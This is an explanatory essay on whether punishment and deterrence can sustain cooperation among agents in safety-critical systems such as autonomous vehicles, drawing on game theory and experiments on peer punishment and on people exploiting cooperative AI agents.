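# Whether punishment can sustain cooperation among agents in safety-critical systems

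## What does it mean for agents to punish one another, and when does cooperation depend on it?

In game theory, a punishment (or sanction) is an action that lowers another agent's payoff in response to its misconduct. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a trading program or a self-driving car. Economists and biologists have long studied punishment as an explanation for why agents cooperate when each could gain by cheating. The question now also arises for machines that share roads and networks with people. Researchers have studied it most directly in autonomous vehicles.

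Suppose two cars reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at about the same time. The nearer car has right of way, so the farther one should wait. But the farther car can drive on anyway, as *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out when introducing an experiment with human drivers. If the nearer car runs software that puts caution before everything else, it backs off the bridge to avoid a collision, and the driver who broke the rule crosses first. The paper calls this bullying.

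A driver who forces their way across saves a few seconds. If all drivers did it, cars would keep meeting nose to nose on the bridge and everyone would cross later than under the rule. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. To defect is to act selfishly, and to cooperate is to refrain from doing so. The bridge is also part of a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can injure people or seriously damage property or essential services. This limits what a car that was forced to give way can do in return.

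### The basic games

Two small games model most of what happens on the bridge. The table shows one player's payoffs in arbitrary points, using the traditional letters.

| Outcome for this player | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates (T) | 5 | 5 |
| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates while the other defects (S) | 0 | 1 |
| Both defect (P) | 1 | 0 |

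In the prisoner's dilemma, the order is T > R > P > S. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players who meet only once get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In chicken, the order is T > R > S > P, so the best reply to a defector is to yield. Chicken fits the definition of a social dilemma only loosely, because defecting scores higher only against a player who yields.

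Once both cars are on the bridge, the game is close to chicken, with a collision as the outcome P. Bullying works in this game because a driver who is sure that the other car will yield risks nothing by pressing on. In reality a crash would score far below 0, and the worse the crash, the harder it is to believe that the other car would crash rather than yield.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version that most of the experiments below use, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide separately how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing, so a contributor gets back 0.4 for each token given while the group as a whole gets 1.6. Each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, but only 20 if nobody contributes. If three players contribute everything and one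 contributes nothing, the free-rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. In general, a player with endowment y who contributes g earns y − g + a × (the sum of all contributions), where a is the return to each player per token contributed. The dilemma exists whenever a is below 1 but a times the number of players is above 1.

### Kinds of sanction

The simplest response to a defector is to stop cooperating. Tit-for-tat does this by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It needs no special equipment, but it usually hurts the agent that uses it too. If both players in the table's prisoner's dilemma end up defecting, each loses 2 points a round. In a group, withholding cooperation also harms players who did nothing wrong. A contributor who withholds 20 tokens to punish one free-rider leaves each of the other three players with 8 fewer tokens, though only one of them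 was free-riding.

Costly peer punishment lets an agent choose whom to punish. The agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the target's by a larger amount. On the bridge, a car that blocks yesterday's bully loses time, and so does anyone queuing behind it. In third-party punishment, the agent that accepts this loss is a witness rather than the victim, such as a driver who saw the bullying and later refuses to let the offender merge. A witness has less to gain than the victim. It may also have seen less of what happened, which raises the risk of a false sanction, the punishment of an agent that did nothing wrong.

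In institutional punishment, a body set up for the purpose, such as a platform, certificate authority or regulator, punishes offenders. Members or taxpayers fund it whether or not anyone offends, and no individual agent has to confront the offender. The more agents it has authority over, the more harm it can do, since a mistaken rule or a corrupt official affects all of them.

Exclusion removes an agent from the system or cuts off its access to resources. The excluders often lose little at the time, though they forgo whatever the excluded agent would have contributed later. The harm can be very large, and much of it may fall on people who had no part in the offence, such as the passengers of a barred vehicle or households served by a disconnected controller. Loss of reputation can have a similar effect without anyone ordering it, because other agents learn of the misconduct and decline to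 deal with the offender. Those agents give up the dealings they would have had and have to keep records. A false report can lead others to avoid an innocent agent for a long time.

### Do people pay to punish?

Standard theory predicts that selfish strangers will not punish one another, because punishing costs money and brings nothing back. Potential free-riders should foresee this and contribute nothing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested this prediction on 112 students in Zurich. The students played the four-person game described above for ten periods with punishment and ten without. In the punishment condition, they saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by 10%, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30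 tokens for ten. Some students stayed in the same group throughout ("partners"), and the others met a new random group each period ("strangers").

The prediction was badly wrong. Strangers contributed an average of 11.5 of their 20 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without it. Partners contributed 17.0 and 7.5, and the gap widened over time. In the last period, 82.5% of partners contributed everything when punishment was available, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing when it was not. Punishment also targeted low contributors. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two thirds of that period's earnings. In 89% of cases, partners who had been holding back responded to a sanction by giving more in the next period.

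Punishment can raise contributions without raising earnings, because every sanction destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the punished. In both of Fehr and Gächter's treatments, groups at first earned less with punishment than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth period on, and about 20% more in the last period. Strangers earned more only in the last two periods. Punishment in this experiment was something like an investment, and groups that would soon separate had little time to recover it.

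If people could choose, would they join a group with punishment? Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach put this to 84 participants in 2006. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, describe the design and repeated it exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In each of 30 rounds, the members of a 12-person group chose between playing a public goods game with sanctions and playing one without. Under the sanctioning rules, a token could take three tokens from another player or give one. (The original authors speak of a "sanctioning institution", but the members did the sanctioning themselves, so this is peer punishment and not institutional punishment.)

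In the first round of the 2006 experiment, only 36.9% of participants chose the game with sanctions, and they earned less than the rest. By the last round, 92.9% were choosing it. They contributed an average of 19.3 of 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the game without sanctions, and earned 51.4 tokens, compared with 41.9. The replication met all of its preset criteria in five laboratories. In Oxford and Warsaw, final earnings were not significantly higher under sanctions, and in Oxford only 63.9% of participants were choosing the game with sanctions by the end. The overall pattern looks solid, at least for European participants. It is less clear how much of it is due to punishment, because players could also reward one another.

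### Who pays for the punishing?

These results don't explain why anyone pays to punish when others could do it instead. In one variant of the game, each token spent on punishment removes 3 from the target. A free-rider who withholds 20 tokens gains 12, so punishment must remove more than 12 to make free-riding unprofitable. If one member spends 5 tokens, the free-rider loses 15, which is enough. If the free-rider then contributes everything, each of the other three members earns 8 more tokens in the next period, including the two who spent nothing. All three want the free-rider punished, but each would prefer that somebody else paid the 5 tokens. Leaving the cost of punishment to others while benefiting from the cooperation it produces is called second-order free-riding. It is a second public goods problem, in addition to the one punishment was meant to solve.

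In the 2006 experiment, 22% of high contributors punished low contributors, and in Lo Iacono and colleagues' seven laboratories the share ranged from 16% to 30%. Most cooperators therefore left punishment to a minority. That doesn't necessarily mean they were shirking, since a few punishers may have been enough. Still, it shows how much a group can depend on the few members willing to pay to punish.

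The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), a "metanorm" of punishing those who fail to punish. In his computer simulations, where players imitated successful strategies, a norm backed only by ordinary punishment tended to collapse because punishers did worse than lenient players, but a metanorm could sustain it. Someone must then spend tokens to punish the non-punishers, but the amount needed shrinks at each level. At the same three-to-one rate, 2 tokens of punishment can deter a member who would save 5 by not punishing, and 1 token can deter a member who would save those 2. If the threat works, nobody has to spend anything at the higher levels.

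A metanorm requires that agents can see who failed to punish. Fehr and Gächter's participants learned how many punishment points they themselves had received, but not who had punished whom among the others. They punished even though no metanorm compelled them to, and even when they were grouped with strangers and had no prospect of benefiting later. Fehr and Gächter explain this by a dislike of being the "sucker" who cooperates while others free-ride. An artificial agent has no such motive unless its designer or its training supplies one. A metanorm also multiplies the number of sanctions whenever the threat of punishment fails, which matters little when the stakes are tokens.

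### When punishment goes wrong

Players in these games can punish anyone in their group, not only free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-person game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, at the three-to-one rate and in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In every city, some participants punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the paper calls antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne. In other cities, most of all Muscat and Athens, participants punished such people about as harshly as they punished free-riders.

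When participants could punish one another, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens, and were almost always lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). Compared with the game without punishment, contributions roughly doubled in Boston, from 9.3 to 18.0, and nearly tripled in Melbourne, from 4.9. In Athens they went from 6.4 to 5.7, and in Riyadh from 7.6 to 6.9. Punishment made no significant difference to cooperation in five of the 16 cities.

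Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains much of this antisocial punishment. The more punishment participants received in one round, the more they gave in the next to people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker disapproval of things like tax evasion and fare-dodging, but that correlation comes from only 16 student groups and does not establish causation. The term "antisocial punishment" is also slightly too broad, because it includes a low contributor punishing an equally low contributor, perhaps in the hope that both will give more. But punishing cooperators weakens the incentive to cooperate, whatever the motive.

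Herrmann's participants did not know who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to retaliate against. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which participants learned who had punished them and could punish back. People retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

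An earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), gives more detail on 36 participants who met in changing groups. Compared with the game without any punishment, contributions rose in two sessions (from 4.0 to 6.8 tokens and from 3.2 to 5.8) and fell in the third (from 3.6 to 2.5). By the last period they averaged 3.1 tokens, against 9.3 in a control session where punished participants could not retaliate. The samples are small, and the paper reports an overall mean of 3.77 under counter-punishment, although its session figures average about 5.0. The decline over time is better supported than the claim that counter-punishment cancels nearly all the benefit of punishment from the start.

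*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* reports experiments in which players kept fixed identifiers and some could talk to one another. When players could retaliate against those who punished them, cooperation was no lower than in earlier games without counter-punishment. Communication raised both contributions and earnings, whether or not players could retaliate.

The largest test so far had similar results. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, from group size to the price of a sanction. They ran each setting with and without punishment. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns when nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns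 when everybody contributes everything, punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second round of experiments, the drop was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and just short of statistical significance.

The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages, ranging in the second round from a 44% loss in one setting to a 29% gain in another. The best single predictor of the effect was whether the players could chat. In Alsobay and colleagues' baseline, people contributed 73% with no punishment available, whereas Fehr and Gächter's strangers had contributed less than a fifth. Cooperation seems to depend on punishment mainly where nothing else supports it, among anonymous players who cannot talk and will not meet again. Where cooperation has other support, punishment can add less and its costs matter more.

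### From tokens to collisions

In all of these experiments, the worst a sanction could do was take away tokens. Fehr and Gächter also prevented punishment from pushing a target's earnings from the project below zero. An unjust punishment in Athens or a round of retaliation in London left some students with less money, and bystanders lost nothing. A car that punishes another by refusing to give way on a bridge, however, endangers everyone in both vehicles, and Cooper and colleagues note that unrestricted punishment could include deliberately crashing into the other car. In a power network, disconnecting a misbehaving controller could cut off the supply to a hospital.

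Fehr and Gächter conclude that groups had to establish the threat of punishment by actually punishing before they saw any gain, so the laboratory results do not suggest that a threat alone would be enough. In their stranger groups, participants imposed 368 sanctions on people who had held something back, over 720 individual turns. Nobody would accept dangerous manoeuvres on a public road at anything like that rate. Drivers would also have no reason to fear a collision if they knew the other car was built never to risk one.

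## How much deterrence is left when dangerous punishments are ruled out?

A punishment deters when the offender expects to lose more later than it gains now. Game theorists study this trade-off in repeated games, where players can base each choice on what happened in earlier rounds. The main result, the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pattern of payoffs that leaves each of them above a certain floor. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future and who carry out a threat only if doing so is in their own interest when the time comes.

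### The floor under a punishment

The floor is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who replies as well as it can. If the target earns u(b, a) when the punishers choose action a and it replies with b, its best reply to a earns max_b u(b, a), and the floor is the smallest of these amounts over all the punishers' actions, min_a max_b u(b, a). In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a target can earn at most 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the floor is 1. It is also 1 in chicken, even though a collision scores 0, because a player facing a defector can yield and earn 1.

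A threat to crash therefore lowers the floor only if the punisher can ram a car that is trying to get out of the way. Suppose the punisher can do this, and can also impose a long delay or a mild one. Whatever the target does, its payoff for the round is −20 if it is rammed, 1 if it gets a long delay and 2.5 if it gets a mild one. The floor is −20 when all three sanctions are available and 1 without ramming. It rises to 2.5 if long delays are also too dangerous, perhaps because a stationary car might be hit from behind. A safe punishment uses only actions that keep the risk of accident within the limit set for ordinary operation, so if mild delays are the only sanction within that limit, no safe punishment can push the target's payoff below 2.5.

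The same holds in general. Crossing entries off a list can't make its smallest number any smaller, so forbidding the punisher's dangerous actions raises the floor or leaves it where it was. (This covers a ban on the punisher alone. If the same rule stops the target from escaping a blockade by mounting the pavement, the target's best reply gets worse too, and the floor may fall.)

Players can enforce fewer arrangements when the floor is higher. With the floor at 1, two cars could sustain a priority rule that gives one an average of 2 points a round and the other 3.5. With the floor at 2.5 they could not, because the first car would do better to break the rule and accept the punishment. They could still sustain mutual cooperation at 3 points each, only 0.5 points above the floor. In Cooper and colleagues' version of the bridge, the minmax punishment is to block the other car indefinitely, but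 they chose a milder, capped punishment.

### Patience and recognition

How patient must a player be for the threat to work? The discount factor δ measures patience. It is a number between 0 and 1 giving the weight of the next round against the present one, including the chance that there is a next round. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², one three rounds away δ³, and so on. T and R are the payoffs from exploiting a cooperator and from mutual cooperation, as before, and P is now the payoff in each round of punishment. A player who always cooperates receives R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects and then faces punishment for ever receives T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

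R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5 and R = 3, the threat of ramming (P = −20) requires a δ of only 2/25, or 0.08, so it would deter even an agent that hardly cared about the next round. The long delay (P = 1) requires 2/4, or 0.5, and the mild delay (P = 2.5) requires 2/2.5, or 0.8. As P approaches 3, the required δ approaches 1, and a sanction that leaves the offender with a payoff of 3 or more deters nobody.

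Deterrence can also fail abruptly as sanctions get milder. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent cooperation is possible when the discount factor (the weight players give the next round's payoffs relative to this round's) is 0.5. At any lower value, the only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) is for both players to defect in every round.

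People seem to respond to the future roughly as this theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared how participants played prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length with how they played ones in which chance decided whether there would be another round. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism, by close to the amount the theory predicted.

The formula assumes that the same two players meet in every round and recognise each other, which is rarely true on a road. If an offender instead exploits every agent it can, and a share r of its later encounters are with past victims that recognise it, it earns P in those encounters and T in the rest. The same algebra then gives δ × r ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so a lower chance of meeting a past victim that recognises the offender has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

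If r is 5%, even the threat of ramming fails, however patient the offender is. The offender loses 20 points in one encounter out of twenty and gains 5 in each of the others, an average of 3.75, which is more than the 3 points from cooperating. At δ = 0.95, a threat would have to leave the offender with about −37 points in each punished encounter to deter it. Where agents rarely meet again, a punisher acting alone would need harsher threats, which safety rules out.

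### Forgiveness, mistakes and accidents

Punishment doesn't have to last for ever. Suppose that the punisher imposes k rounds of punishment and then returns to cooperation. Both streams of payoffs are the same after those rounds, so only the first k + 1 rounds matter. The offender gains T − R at once and loses R − P in each round of punishment, and cooperating is at least as good if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^k).

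At δ = 0.95, the offender's discounted loss from the long delay is 1.9 points after one round and about 3.7 after two. The offender gains 2 points, so two rounds are enough. The mild delay removes only 0.5 points a round before discounting, so it needs five rounds. The table compares the three sanctions at δ = 0.95. The recognition column is for permanent punishment, and the other two columns are for agents that meet in every round.

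| Sanction | Share of encounters in which someone must recognise and punish the offender | Rounds of punishment needed | Target's total loss, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramming (P = −20) | 8% | 1 | 21.9 |
| Long delay (P = 1) | 53% | 2 | 3.7 |
| Mild delay (P = 2.5) | 84% | 5 | 2.1 |

When the same agents keep meeting, most of the harm from ramming is more than deterrence requires. Ramming takes away almost 22 points to deter an offence worth 2, and two rounds of delay also deter it. Ruling out ramming weakens deterrence much more in the recognition column, where the required share rises from 8% to more than half.

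Forgiveness matters more when agents can misread each other. Suppose a car's sensors wrongly report bullying in one round out of 100. Under permanent punishment, cooperation lasts about 100 rounds on average and then ends for good, although nobody did anything wrong. Under the two-round rule, the same mistake interrupts cooperation for two rounds out of about 102. Tit-for-tat falls between the two. After one mistaken retaliation, two players using it take turns exploiting each other, which lowers their average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 2.5 until another mistake happens to end the cycle.

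Once the threat of punishment is strong enough to deter, extra rounds add no deterrence, but a falsely accused agent still has to undergo them. The rule can only be so lenient, though, because a sanction deters only if an offender loses at least the 2 points it stood to gain. A false sanction of the same size therefore takes at least 2 points from an innocent agent.

Another way to forgive is to punish only some of the time. Two rounds of long delay take away 3.7 points, but a loss of 2 is enough to deter an offence, so a car could impose the delays after only 54% of offences and still deter them. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* uses this idea in a model where cooperation sometimes fails by accident, and each failure triggers punishment only with a certain probability. Even with these strategies, players do worse as accidental failures become more common or the gain from defecting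 rises.

Punishment can also cause accidents. Suppose that each round of punishment carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash that injures people, and that such a crash means a loss of 10,000 units (the −20 used above would represent only minor damage, such as a dented bumper). The expected loss is then one unit per round, shared in some way between the punisher, the target and anyone nearby. Two rounds of long delay produce an expected loss of 2 units, as much as the offender gained. Five rounds of mild delay produce an expected loss of 5 units if each round is equally risky. A milder sanction is therefore not necessarily safer, because it exposes people to risk for longer. To be as safe overall as the long delay, the mild delay would need a crash risk of no more than 1 in 25,000 per round.

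If punishment deters almost everyone, these losses seldom occur. But strangers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment imposed about one sanction for every two turns. At that rate, expected accident losses from even one-round sanctions would be about half a unit per turn, out of the 3 that cooperation is worth.

### Would the punisher go through with it?

A threat deters only if the target believes it. By the time punishment is due, the offence has already happened, and punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off too. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore require that punishers have their own reason to punish at that moment (a subgame-perfect equilibrium). A metanorm like Axelrod's, under which agents who fail to punish are themselves punished, can supply that reason. With tokens, the punishments the metanorm needed got smaller at each level.

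Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the required punishments get longer instead. In each round of punishment the target earns 0 and the punisher earns −2, so making the punisher act requires the threat of a longer punishment than the one that deters the original offender. Enforcing that longer punishment requires an even longer one. Because players discount the future, very distant rounds hardly count, and eventually no punishment is long enough. Ramming another car as punishment could easily have this structure, since the crash also harms the punisher.

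The solution for two players is simpler. After a defection, both players keep each other's payoffs low for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. If either stops early, the count restarts. The punisher continues because that is the quickest way back to cooperation. With the long delay, a blocker that also earns 1 point a round accepts two such rounds to get back to 3 points a round.

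With three or more players, the punishers receive slightly higher payoffs afterwards as a reward. This works only if the group can reward some members without rewarding everyone equally. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, and no credible threat can hold them below what they earn in a certain one-round equilibrium. Controllers that share a power supply could be in a similar position, because cutting it to punish one would hurt them all. Where such problems don't arise, credible threats may work as well as any others. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, give conditions under which sufficiently patient players can achieve with credible threats everything they could achieve with any threats.

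On the bridge, a threat to go first out of turn is easy to believe, because in the chicken payoffs the punisher earns 5 if the target yields, while the target earns 1. A threat to keep going when the other car also keeps coming is much harder to believe, since the punisher would earn 0 by persisting and 1 by yielding.

A manufacturer could make that second threat credible by programming the car never to yield after an offence, but two such cars would collide if each had wrongly recorded an offence by the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers of giving AI agents the power to commit themselves, and proposes research into limiting that power.

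Uncertainty can also make a threat credible. If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it because nobody can punish them afterward. Cooperating in the round before then can't change what happens in the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can survive in a long game with a known end if each player sees a small chance that the other is "crazy" and would punish even against its own interest. Human drivers often benefit from this doubt, because other drivers know they might be reckless. A car with a well-known safety policy loses this benefit, because it can credibly threaten only what its policy allows.

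### Enforcement among strangers

Rare meetings are less of a problem if agents other than the victim also punish. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the folk theorem to populations whose members keep changing partners. Defecting against one agent brings sanctions from others, and in one of its results this sustains cooperation even when each agent knows only what has happened to itself.

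In the contagious version, each agent cooperates until a partner cheats it, then defects against every later partner. Those partners start defecting too, and the defection eventually reaches the agent that started it. An agent that foresees this may prefer to keep cooperating. Ellison (1994) found in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* that players need not be excessively patient to sustain this equilibrium, even when they cannot recognise one another. The equilibrium can also withstand small amounts of noise and remain nearly efficient.

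In a safety-critical system, a failed threat would do great harm. If 1,000 cars meet in random pairs each round and one of them cheats, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. After ten rounds nearly two thirds of the cars are defecting, and after twelve almost all are. Nearly every car that suffers has done nothing wrong. Ellison's first construction uses a public random signal to tell everyone when to start cooperating again, and he shows that players can do without it if they are patient enough. But a car that always defects because of a fault would keep restarting the process. The theory also assumes that each agent reasons correctly about how a whole population will respond, which is a lot to expect of a driver deciding whether to force their way across a bridge.

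Shared records allow strangers to punish only the offender. If cars could look up whether another car had recently bullied anyone, the share of encounters in which the offender faced punishment could rise from 5% to the share of cars that consulted the record. At δ = 0.95, the long delay would start to deter bullying when 53% of cars consulted the record, and the mild delay when 84% did. This assumes that the record is accurate, that the offender cannot get a new identity, and that strangers will punish at a loss to themselves. The last assumption raises the problem of second-order free-riding again.

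### Announcing the threat

If potential offenders know in advance who punishes, fewer punishments may deter them just as well. Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, tested this in simulations with 100 agents that played one-off prisoner's dilemmas with each other and tended to imitate whoever was doing well. Punishers gave up p of their own payoff to reduce a defector's by q. In the new version, they could also give up a small amount to advertise the punishment to later opponents. The model also included "fearful" defectors, which cooperated with any punisher whose signal they had seen and defected against everyone else.

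Without signals, punishment raised cooperation only if the target lost more than three times as much as the punisher. When sending a signal barely reduced the sender's payoff, about half of the population cooperated even if the punisher lost more than the target, and about 70% cooperated once the target lost more than 1.5 times as much as the punisher. Average payoffs were also usually much higher with signalling. When the target's loss was larger relative to the punisher's, they were around 75 with signalling and around −25 without it. Universal cooperation would bring 99.

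There were exceptions. When punishing was very expensive, average payoffs fell sharply with signalling. With expensive signals, cooperation could rise while average payoffs fell.

The benefit of signalling depends heavily on the fearful defectors, which heed the signal and which the designers chose to include in the model. In one of Cimpeanu and Han's examples with ordinary defectors, punishers and defectors do equally well when punishers make up 50% of the population. That point rises to 60% when punishers also give up some payoff to signal. By the paper's own payoffs, punishers spread only above that point, so signalling makes it harder for them to get started, although Cimpeanu and Han interpret the change as a slight advantage for signalling.

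The model also leaves out bluffing. A punisher in the model sends its signal only after it has punished someone, whereas a real agent might claim to be tough without ever punishing anyone. If bluffing were common, offenders would have little reason to take signals seriously.

Warnings are attractive for a car because they create little risk of their own and can reach drivers the car has never met. Cooper and colleagues had their virtual car sound its horn when a human bullied it, and reported anecdotally that participants did not understand the car's later behaviour without the horn. But a warning cannot make the sanction any larger, so a car that can safely impose only a mild delay has only a mild delay to warn of.

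### Replacing the threat with a harmless substitute

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to keep the effect of a dangerous threat without the damage when it fails. It applies to players who delegate their decisions, as an owner might to a car's software. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before. The players do not have to predict how their delegates would have played under the original instructions.

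In the paper's main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a delegate, with or without an army, who can demand the desert or refrain. If both demand it with armies, they fight a war and score −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other 0. If both refrain, they get 1 each. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so by default both delegates would come armed.

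The countries can instead agree to send delegates without armies and instruct them to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The delegates then face the same choice with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same decisions. If their demands clash, however, there is no war, and the outcome is actually worth 1 to each country. The other outcomes are worth the same as before.

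Two car companies could do something similar on the bridge. Their cars would settle right of way by exchanging messages. If both insisted, the software would score the round as a crash, but the cars would actually stop for a few seconds and then let the nearer one cross. The penalty for a crash would still influence the software's choices.

This would make conflict safer but not fairer, because a car whose software would have won by bullying in the original game would still win in the substitute. The companies must also be able to see each other's instructions, which must be binding and apply only if the other company gives matching ones. Otherwise a company could tell its car to insist every time, knowing that a clash would be harmless.

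The guarantee also requires two assumptions about how the delegates play. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions does not change their behaviour. The second is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the first assumption becomes implausible if delegates can make further commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. This is a serious limitation for agents that punish one another, since most of the deterrence in this section comes from repeated play.

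In one version, only one side needs to commit. In an example from the paper, one player is tempted to steal from a shared resource, so the other tightly controls access, which leaves them with 1 and 2 points. If the first player binds its delegate not to steal, the second does better by allowing free access, and each gets 4. No punishment is needed because the first player has given up the option to steal. This works only if the tempted player can make a commitment that the other believes.

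Later work relaxes or extends some of these conditions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards from what happened in the game, including "disarmament", a promise not to use certain actions. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider players who do form beliefs about how others will act. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, follow up on the original proposal by analysing an outside party that chooses which game a group will play, as a regulator might choose traffic rules.

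Human drivers are a harder case than other software. They can see whether a manufacturer keeps its promise that its car won't ram or block anyone, but they cannot bind themselves to give up anything in return. If the manufacturer makes that promise anyway, the risk of a crash falls, but every driver also learns how little the car can do to stop them from pushing in.

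## Are vehicles that always yield exploited?

In chicken, a driver's better move depends on how likely the other car is to yield. Suppose that a crash scores −1,000 points instead of the 0 in the first section's table, and that the other car yields with probability p. A driver who pushes in then expects 5p − 1,000(1 − p) points, and one who waits expects 3p + (1 − p). Pushing in is better only if p is above 99.8%, so waiting is better if there is even a 1-in-400 chance that a human driver will keep coming.

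If everyone knows that a car will never risk a collision, the probability p that it yields is 1. Pushing in then earns 5 points and waiting earns 3, however bad a crash would be, so the car loses its bargaining power.

This argument assumes that drivers can recognise such a car and believe that it will yield. It also assumes that they care only about their own time. People often let others into traffic when they gain nothing by it, and they might do the same for a driverless car.

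### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments with 1,975 people to test whether people exploit cooperative machines. Each participant played one game once, for money, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent that cooperated about as often as people did. The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. If distrust makes people cooperate less with machines, they should also expect machines to cooperate less.

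The first four experiments used chicken, the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the stag hunt. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI agent to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
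|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Trust game (second player) | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People cooperated significantly less with AI agents in the first three games, where a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. There was no significant drop in the stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator brings no gain, so people were not just trying to outscore the AI.

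If people had cared only about money, they would have exploited human partners as well. In the chicken experiment, where 69% of human partners cooperated, defecting earned an average of 69 points and cooperating about 54, yet most people cooperated with a human. Guilt may be part of the reason. In a later game, 43% of participants returned a favour from a person but only 22% returned one from an AI agent, and those who exploited the AI agent felt less guilty about it. Karpus and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car cannot give anyone an angry look.

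The gaps in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are less certain than the one in the trust game. Both were significant in one-sided tests but would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in two-sided ones. Exploitation was also somewhat weaker when the researchers repeated the chicken game with new descriptions of the AI agent. But the trust game may be the better guide for a car that always yields, because its second player decides after the partner has cooperated, much like a driver who is certain that the other car will give way.

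Other experiments had similar results. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 studies with computerised players, which found that people act more selfishly towards them than towards human players. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas with AI agents they could communicate with. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair ones, which occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, got as much cooperation from people as other people did.

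The effect also depends on where people live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 56% of second players cooperated with an AI agent and 66% with a person, not a significant difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 42% and 41%. The researchers conclude that exploitation is absent in Japan, but a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. The evidence better supports the claim that exploitation is weaker there than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

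### When the car prevents the crash

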